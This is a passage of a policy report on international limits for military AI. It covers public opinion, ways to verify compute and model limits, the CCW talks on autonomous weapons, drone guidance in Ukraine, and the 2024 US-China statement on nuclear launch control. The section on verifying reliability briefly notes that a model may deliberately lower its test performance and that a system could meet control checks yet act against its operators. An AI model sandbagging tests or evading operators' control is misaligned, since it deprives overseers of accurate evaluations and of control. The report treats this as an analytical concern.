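In a 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the US government also acted against majority opinion. Anthropic wanted to restrict military uses of its models. In a February poll by ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, 53 per cent of respondents said AI companies should be allowed to impose such restrictions, including a ban on use in autonomous weapons, while only 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access. A March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, found that three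 quarters of 2,200 adults supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of its restrictions. The dispute was with a domestic supplier, so it is only indirect evidence of how the government would treat a treaty.

The effect is weak partly because few people think much about the subject. Horowitz described autonomous weapons as a minor issue for the American public, and one that most people know little about. Voters who dislike the weapons but vote on other issues give a government no reason to change its position.

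Leaders can also shape the public opinion that is supposed to restrain them. Allison and colleagues note that when the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision while most Republicans opposed it. Both parties' supporters had earlier backed arming Ukraine, so many people probably judged the weapon by who was sending it.

Public opinion is therefore more likely to help a government that already wants a limit than to force one on a government that doesn't. It may also affect some rival governments more than others. Chinese respondents were more supportive than most in both international studies, and their government does not face competitive elections. If public pressure restrained only democracies, it could make them more cautious about using autonomous weapons without making an agreement with China more likely.

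## Whether compliance with AI limits can be checked

Two governments may both be willing to give up a weapon that is dangerous or of little use to them, and still fail to agree because neither can check whether the other is complying. Biological weapons are hard to control and of doubtful use in battle, but checking a ban on them is difficult because, as Daley notes, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. This is one reason the 1972 convention banning them still has no inspectors.

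AI raises the same problem, since companies and armies use the same chips and often the same programs. The chips are easier to monitor than the programs, because the chips used to train a program may fill a warehouse-sized building that satellites can photograph.

### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that whether this prevents an arms control agreement depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely if distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the treaty if integration is high, which increases the harm from transparency that Coe and Vaynman described.

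Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since about 1760. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had included everything states had limited. They then rated each technology high or low on distinguishability and integration. For distinguishability, they considered a technology's physical features, how developers produce it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. For integration, they considered its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Some ratings changed over time, so the dataset has 29 cases.

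| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements with few problems of verification. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements by accepting close inspection or limiting only a few activities. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement, and states cannot verify it well. |

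Long-range rockets are good evidence for the theory because their rating changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet side refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

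Space technology changed in the opposite direction. During the 1970s civilian spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to satellites, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count its Space Shuttle as a weapon. Relations between the two countries were also getting worse, but the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1979 they signed an agreement on missiles.

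The dataset has limits. The researchers who proposed the theory also made the ratings, and rating everything as either high or low hides large differences. Only five cases fall in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone", and one of those is motor vehicles.

### Where AI falls

AI is not in the dataset, which leaves out components and technologies that only improve other weapons. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe quickly rate some of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of military purpose would be hidden in the source code, and access to that code could reveal secrets about other weapons and commercial products. They predict that this will defeat efforts to control military AI even after governments better understand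 what it can do.

That prediction is too broad if it covers every part of AI. Daley considers the computing clusters that train frontier models harder to check than missile silos but easier than biotechnology. Outsiders can find such a cluster, but the same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. The chance of verifying a limit therefore depends on whether it applies to software, hardware, conduct or compute.

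### Software, hardware and conduct

An inspector can check how software behaves by testing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could test another's AI model without either side learning the other's secrets. The test could run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's files, so that the inspector could confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

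In principle, the inspected state then reveals only the test results, but chips in 2024 were probably not secure enough to resist a determined government. Letting inspectors read the code instead would expose some of the state's most valuable secrets.

Any later update to a model changes its fingerprint, so the inspector would know that the model had changed but not whether the change mattered. Developers often alter a model between outside testing and release. A treaty would have to require either new tests after each update or a secure log showing how much the new version differs from the tested one.

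Visible hardware is much easier to check. A treaty could limit a weapon's size, range or explosive load, and an inspector could measure these without seeing any code. The inspected state would reveal little beyond the weapon's outward design. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way, because battleships had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked.

A software update may change what permitted hardware does without changing the hardware's measurements. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and new software might turn the first into the second overnight. A hardware limit can cap the damage an autonomous weapon could do, but checking compliance with it does not reveal whether a person chose the target.

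States can also agree to limit behaviour, for example by keeping uncrewed ships a certain distance from each other's vessels. Each side can check compliance with its own radar and satellites, so neither has to reveal anything new. Vaynman and Volpe think limits on behaviour are more promising than limits on capability for technologies in the dead zone, although states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

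Outsiders can see that a ship came too close, but not whether a program or an officer steered it. A navy would have to disclose its mission records to prove that an officer did, and those records also show how it operates. A ship's good conduct is also weak evidence of how it will behave after its software is replaced.

### Compute

Scher and Thiergart studied how countries could verify limits on large training runs. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars to break an agreement, and wanted checks that would make a forbidden run take at least 100 times as long.

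The first step in checking compliance is to find the AI chips. Inspectors could count them in declared data centres and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. This would require no new technology, but governments would have to admit the inspectors. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so tracking new chips is easier than finding the millions already sold.

The second task is to show that known chips are not being used in a forbidden training run. This is hard because training a model and using it involve the same basic arithmetic. The main checks differ in how much they reveal.

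| Check | What the inspector sees | What the state reveals | Effect of later software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Their number, type and location | The size of its computing base | The count stays correct, but the same chips may achieve more |
| Limiting data flow between small groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | The layout of the data centre | New training methods may need less communication, which weakens the check |
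| Comparing power use with an approved pattern | Electricity and network readings | Its code, during an initial review | A major change requires another review |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Whether the results match | In principle only the answer, if both sides trust the centre that does the re-running | The method still works, but every new run needs its own records |
| Placing a secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is following the rules | Depends on what the processor reports | An international body could update the rules remotely |

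An operator would combine such checks into an account of how it used its chips. In a hypothetical case, a centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needed 5 million chip-hours would take almost 14 months using only the unexplained hours, so inspectors would have time to investigate. Real accounts are less exact. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that a developer honestly declares as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

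Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they describe need years of development. The secure processors would take roughly two to five years, and both sides would have to believe that nobody had built in a secret weakness. Better ways of spreading training over several sites also make it harder to exempt small data centres from inspection.

### Tests of the mechanisms

Researchers have recently designed more verification methods than they have tested. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that most of the attention goes to monitoring known chips. They consider this monitoring a solvable problem, if only because inspectors can shut a facility down as a last resort. They expect the search for undeclared facilities to fail first as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller.

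Using public data, the research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. In a separate test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the test is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

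*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a declared data centre and the outside world. It would send inspectors hashes of the traffic but not the traffic itself. The inspectors could later pick some hashes and ask the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to them. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

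Nobody has yet shown that the device works. The design also assumes that someone is guarding the building, and it directly detects only results being sent out by cable, not the forbidden computing itself. Monitoring equipment closer to the chips would detect more, but Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult.

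Checks after the event may also come too late. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they learn what happened without having been warned beforehand.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring may hinder negotiators, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

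A government that fears exposing its secrets hands over less information. The monitoring side is then less sure that the government is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more secrets, which gives the government another reason to withhold information. Daley adds that there is no scientific way to determine how much doubt is acceptable. The numbers of inspections that Moscow and Washington proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks were political judgements.

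An example made for this report shows when he would be right. Suppose a monitor needs 40 per cent of a data centre's records to detect cheating in time, and the inspected state is willing to release up to 60 per cent. Both would accept any share between the two. Better analysis then lets the monitor manage with 30 per cent, but it also extracts more secrets from each record, so the state will release only 25 per cent. Monitoring has improved, but agreement is no longer possible. If the state were instead willing to release 55 per cent, the room for agreement would have grown from 20 percentage points to 25. The room grows only if better tools reduce the data a monitor needs by more than they reduce the data a state will release.

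Some historical evidence supports optimism about checking compliance. Satellites improved greatly during the Cold War, and some scholars credit them with making the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. But neither superpower needed the other's consent to photograph it from orbit, whereas a government can refuse to release records from inside a data centre. The sensor that American negotiators devised for the 1987 missile treaty is a closer precedent for checking data centres, because it let inspectors check one fact about a missile without learning the rest.

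Daley wants AI monitoring to work on the same principle, which he calls filterability. Each check should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that it does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Cankaya and colleagues' device follows a similar approach and is equally unproven.

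Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for immature technology. But they assume global political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. If governments were that frightened, they might accept inspectors in their data centres, and Daley's cycle would hardly begin. In an ordinary rivalry Daley's account is more plausible, although he describes what could happen and gives no case in which better monitoring prevented an agreement.

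### Whether acting early helps

Some kinds of monitoring are much easier to build in than to add later. Chips leave the factory with the security features their makers chose, and new designs take over a year to make up a large share of the world's stock. Each year without a register also adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if states could track all new chips from the factory, they would need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement began. Tracking is feasible now because a handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

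Technical cooperation can start before governments agree on any limit. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. Daley recommends similar joint work on AI, but in much shorter cycles.

A compute threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years, because compute is only a stand-in for capability and becomes a worse one as training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. There is also no agreement on where to set the threshold. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

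The following calculation, also made for this reference, shows how ageing affects inspectors. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes *N* chips today and that the number falls by a factor of *g* every year. If inspectors can dependably find facilities with at least *D* chips, the model comes within reach of smaller facilities after

log(*N*/*D*) / log(*g*)

years. With *N* = 100,000 and *D* = 10,000, that takes 3.3 years if the requirement halves every year, and 2.1 years if it falls to a third.

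Negotiators can lower the threshold to keep up, but they then have to monitor many more places. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these probably have nothing to do with frontier AI, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

Even a complete pause in AI development gets harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind it. Both stop developing stronger models, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the later the follower secretly breaks the pause, the faster it can catch up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts at the beginning of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.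 More monitoring can compensate until its burden outweighs the benefit of the pause.

With Gan's illustrative numbers, the pause is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause not worth starting. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes, so the result does not answer Daley's objection.

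Acting early therefore helps most with chip registers, secure hardware and rights of access, which take time to set up and will remain useful if the rules change. It helps least with numerical thresholds. A treaty could make the monitoring permanent and let the parties revise the thresholds, much as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of chemicals. However, a state that has come to dislike the limit can block a new threshold and let the old one become meaningless.

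### Whether inspectors can verify reliability or control

Some proposed limits would require an AI system to be reliable or to remain under human control. An inspector can check these properties only indirectly, by verifying that a particular model passed particular tests. Passing is evidence of reliability only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, which is harder to ensure for software than for a mine's timer. Scher and Thiergart warn that tests can also miss abilities a model has, including when the developer or the model itself deliberately lowers the model's performance.

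Proving reliability to a rival is also unusually risky. An army that shows its target-recognition software fails only in heavy fog tells the enemy when to attack. A government may prefer to disclose only that its system passed a test, but the other side will then have to trust the test.

Inspectors can check some physical parts of control. They can watch an operator cut the power to a data centre, or confirm in a drill that a drone turns back when it loses its radio link. Such checks are useful for a system that runs only on known machines. For other systems, inspectors would first have to find out where every copy is running, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult unless the developer keeps the model in a few closely guarded data centres.

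Current tests cannot establish whether an AI system would obey an order to stop in a situation nobody has tested. Scher and Thiergart think that, after a few years of research, developers could probably train the AI systems of 2024 to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break a treaty, but they expect this to be much harder with more capable systems. Negotiators of a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" will therefore have to specify which switches, records and drills count as evidence of it, and a system could meet all these requirements and still act against its operators' wishes.

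## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions

Governments have tried to set two limits on military AI that would keep humans in control. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no treaty. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents announced, after one meeting, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both efforts began early in the technology's development, so timing alone cannot explain why only one produced an agreement.

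### From a pre-emptive ban to a mixture of bans and rules

When the Geneva talks opened, campaigners wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. By September 2018, 26 of the 88 states taking part supported a complete ban, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel did not support one. France and Germany instead suggested a political declaration on the central role of humans. Russia was ready to accept the declaration, but that proposal failed too.

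A complete ban was hard to define, as Crootof had pointed out in 2015. A broad definition would outlaw naval missile defences already in service, while a narrow one might outlaw nothing. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a way to avoid this problem. States would prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and would regulate all others so that humans kept control of them. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* welcomed the proposal. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its operator cannot foresee the outcome of using force. Most supporters of a treaty now want some version of this approach.

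In 2023 the CCW's group of government experts drafted a more cautious prohibition, on using weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law" (the laws of war). The ICRC objected that this left states free to develop the weapons and ignored ethical concerns about machines that target people. The rule would also have placed no new limit on governments, since they could not lawfully use such a weapon anyway.

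Later that year the parties told the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls the mandate a carefully crafted formula. The mandate let governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one work on the same text. The drafts, as quoted by ThePrint, required "context appropriate human judgment and control". This phrase combines the "judgment" the United States prefers with the "control" that treaty supporters want.

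The text became weaker on the most important points. Early in 2026 some participants complained that it no longer contained previously agreed wording on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. American and Russian delegates later spent about 15 hours amending the draft at a session in Geneva. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that they removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would probably have restrained armies more than anything else in the draft, because a weapon that waits for a person to approve each target is no longer autonomous. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript.

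### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the vote to the whole Assembly, but Anews correctly names the committee.

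The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to the UN News text in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

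Early on 21 November the parties agreed to two more years of work. The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

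Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference president said they had accepted a weaker verb instead, according to Yeni Şafak. Some news reports, including ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), incorrectly said that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations.

Reports also conflict about what France and Germany wanted. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which summarises the Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that favoured a non-binding political document. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can be willing to start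 treaty talks and still prefer a non-binding result. Russia, the United States and Israel clearly opposed binding rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had dragged out the talks in bad faith, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The new mandate is a small advance on the old one because the experts will now write an instrument rather than just elements of one, but it does not restrict any weapons in the meantime.

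### What the main groups of states say

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves the department considerable freedom. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual strike. American delegates have argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by being more precise.

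Russia told the experts in 2017 that the main problem in the discussion was the lack of working examples of the weapons. It accepted that states had banned some weapons in advance, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a class so broad and so poorly understood. Russia has also argued since at least 2018 that existing law is sufficient, and The Insider reports that it still argued this in 2026. It can still make this legal argument once the weapons exist, when its objection about missing examples loses force.

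Supporters of a treaty say there is little time left. Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn called for negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice", in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026). The organisations wanted a one-year mandate, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out at the conference that states have negotiated treaties in 15 months. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

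Russia thus thought 2017 was too early for a ban, and by 2026 Brazil thought rules were already late. The ICRC blog post described earlier predicted that a ban would have its best chance when manufacture and use looked imminent. For autonomous weapons, that period must have fallen largely between 2017 and 2026, and states did not agree on a treaty during it.

### Definitions as bargaining moves

In 2018 China gave the experts a paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics: the weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and proposed that states regulate other autonomous weapons.

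An army is unlikely to want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it would attack its own troops as readily as the enemy and nobody could switch it off. Impossibility of termination is common on its own. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. But the definition covers almost no weapons because it also requires indiscriminate killing and unforeseen learning. A manufacturer could also avoid the definition by fitting an off switch, even one that enemy jamming would make useless.

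Such a definition lets a government support a ban while giving up almost nothing. In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. According to RBC-Ukraine, China was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol in 2026. That support means little until the parties agree what the protocol would cover.

A more generous reading is that China has identified something every state can reject, as the negotiators of the laser ban did. But a blinding laser, unlike what China has identified, was a plausible weapon that some army might well have bought.

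| Source of the definition | Weapons covered | What an army would give up |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Lethal systems that operate without human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn unpredictably | Almost nothing |
| CCW experts' draft, 2023 | Systems that nobody could use lawfully | Nothing that the laws of war allow |
| ICRC, since 2021 | A ban on unpredictable systems and on those that target people, with limits on the rest | Autonomous weapons against people, and some freedom in using the others |
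| US directive | Systems that select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Nothing outright, but commanders must be able to exercise appropriate judgement |

The breadth of the American definition can also help opponents of a treaty, who can object that a general ban would cover those missile defences. The ICRC's two-part approach meets this objection by regulating such systems instead of banning them. Better engineering would remove many weapons from the scope of the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons, but its other ban, on targeting people, would apply however accurate the weapon became.

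### What autonomous guidance has done in Ukraine

Most of the autonomy in small attack drones in Ukraine is limited to the last part of the flight. A pilot flies the drone by video link and marks a target on the screen, and software then steers it the rest of the way. Jamming often cuts the link near the target, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is more likely to hit. Because a person chooses the target, such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here.

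The most quoted figures come from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. She wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could achieve what had previously taken eight or nine. In October 2024 an official of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 per cent.

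How much the software reduces the number of drones needed per hit depends heavily on the hit rate without it. Raising the rate from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the number from about 6.7 to 1.3, a reduction of 80 per cent. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit their target. Such a team needs only 2.3 drones per hit, so the same software would reduce the number by about 43 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their target, which suggests that the typical hit rate is between 15 and 43 per cent.

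None of these figures comes from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Some come from people who develop or promote the technology, and crews may save their best drones for the easiest targets. By 2025 both sides were also flying many drones on thin fibre-optic cables, an alternative that nobody can jam and that keeps the pilot in control throughout, although the cable limits range and can snag. Autonomous guidance seems useful, and probably very useful to inexperienced crews, but exactly how much it helps is uncertain.

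There is much less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones used in Libya were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find" (Article 36, *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*). The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone on their own, though some newspapers called this the first attack by autonomous drones. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026). Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

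These accounts are compatible, because a drone may be able to choose targets without anyone being able to prove afterwards that it did. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly give a task to a group of machines instead of piloting each by hand, and that manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

### Whether positions hardened as the weapons improved

Some governments became more hostile to a treaty as autonomous guidance proved useful, as one would expect if unreliable weapons are easier to ban. Russia was willing in 2018 to endorse a declaration on the central role of humans, but in 2026 it joined the United States in removing the requirement for a human check on targets. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against them in 2025 and 2026.

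But the resolutions also became more demanding, and a new American administration took office in January 2025. Russia's change is just as hard to interpret, because a general statement about the role of humans restricts an army much less than a rule about every strike.

Some states also opposed a treaty before there was much evidence of what autonomous weapons could do. Russia, the United States and Israel refused to support one in 2018, years before autonomous drones had proved useful in Ukraine. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty, according to newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021). These states based their positions on what they expected the weapons to do.

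Support also held up elsewhere. According to the ICRC, 164 states backed the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, which stressed that the problem was urgent. Three years later, 163 supported one that called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots points out that the states in favour of negotiating include some that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

Ukraine fits the prediction least well. It has gained as much as any country from autonomous guidance, yet it supported a new protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua. This position may have carried little risk, because Ukraine could expect Russia to block the protocol, and rules of the kind under discussion might have allowed the drones Ukraine uses now. Still, Ukraine did not reject all limits on a weapon that was useful to it in a war for survival.

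The record therefore supports a weaker form of the prediction. Expected usefulness helps explain which governments oppose a treaty, but there is little sign that measured improvements in reliability changed many governments' positions between 2018 and 2026.

### The consensus rule and relations between the powers

Under the CCW's rules, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision, and Russia has used procedure to delay even routine business. The 2024 annual meeting was informal because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. On the first day of the 2026 conference, Russia blocked the agenda with a demand, supported by no other state, about when observers could speak.

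The consensus rule explains why a large majority did not get its mandate, but not why the minority objected. The CCW adopted the blinding laser protocol under the same rule in 1995, once the United States had obtained the exceptions it wanted. The majority could also negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigners have suggested the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States and Israel would avoid the consensus rule but would not bind three of the states whose restraint matters most.

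Worse relations between the powers are a plausible cause of the obstruction since 2022. ThePrint described geopolitical tensions and the European withdrawals from the landmine treaty as a challenging background to the experts' talks in 2026. But the opposition predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Better relations might have made the talks more civil and perhaps produced a stronger political declaration, but they are less likely to have persuaded the leading developers to accept a binding ban on weapons they expected to need.

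### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments reported afterwards that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The commitment covers only the final decision. It does not mention the satellites and software that warn of an attack, the programs that recommend targets, or uncrewed vehicles that might carry a warhead. If software reported incoming missiles and recommended retaliation, and a president approved it within minutes, a human would still have made the decision.

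The statement is a political declaration and does not legally bind either country. It has no definitions, end date or procedure for complaints. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not party to it. Neither side can check the other's compliance, because that would mean inspecting the systems through which leaders give launch orders. These systems are among any government's most closely guarded secrets, and an enemy who understood them might be able to disable them. Inspections would therefore pose an extreme form of the security risk that Coe and Vaynman associate with transparency.

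The statement still had some diplomatic significance, because by joining it China accepted a principle it had not endorsed before. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

Later efforts have added little. In December 2024, the US Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise human control over nuclear launch decisions. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text on AI or any other subject. At the CCW conference that November, the United States said that Xi and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at that year's APEC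 summit, according to RBC-Ukraine. The subject had widened from nuclear to conventional weapons, but the United States still did not want a binding treaty.

### Why the two presidents could agree

The most obvious reason to keep machines away from nuclear launches is that they are unreliable. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had fired five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

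A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable an automatic launch system would have to be. Suppose it assesses the situation once a minute and wrongly detects an attack once in a million assessments. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false launch in a year is about 41 per cent. If errors are 100 times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent a year. But if two countries each run a system with this lower error rate, the chance of at least one false launch within ten years is still about 10 per cent. Real errors would not be independent, since the same unusual cloud or enemy deception could cause repeated false detections.

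Yet concern about unreliability does not explain the statement very well. If the leaders had mainly feared faulty software, they would have had good reason to include early-warning systems, since a false alarm would start there. They would also have had less reason to rule out a machine that proved more dependable than people, but the statement makes no exception for one.

The low value of automatic launch systems better explains what Biden and Xi agreed to. Such a system gives a leader's most important power to a machine. It offers a real military advantage mainly if an enemy might kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, and missile submarines already reduce that danger. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners in the 1980s considered a fully automatic system but instead built Perimeter, in which officers in a deep bunker would make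 the final decision. If the Soviet government kept people involved even when it feared a surprise attack, Biden and Xi probably gave up very little by agreeing to do the same.

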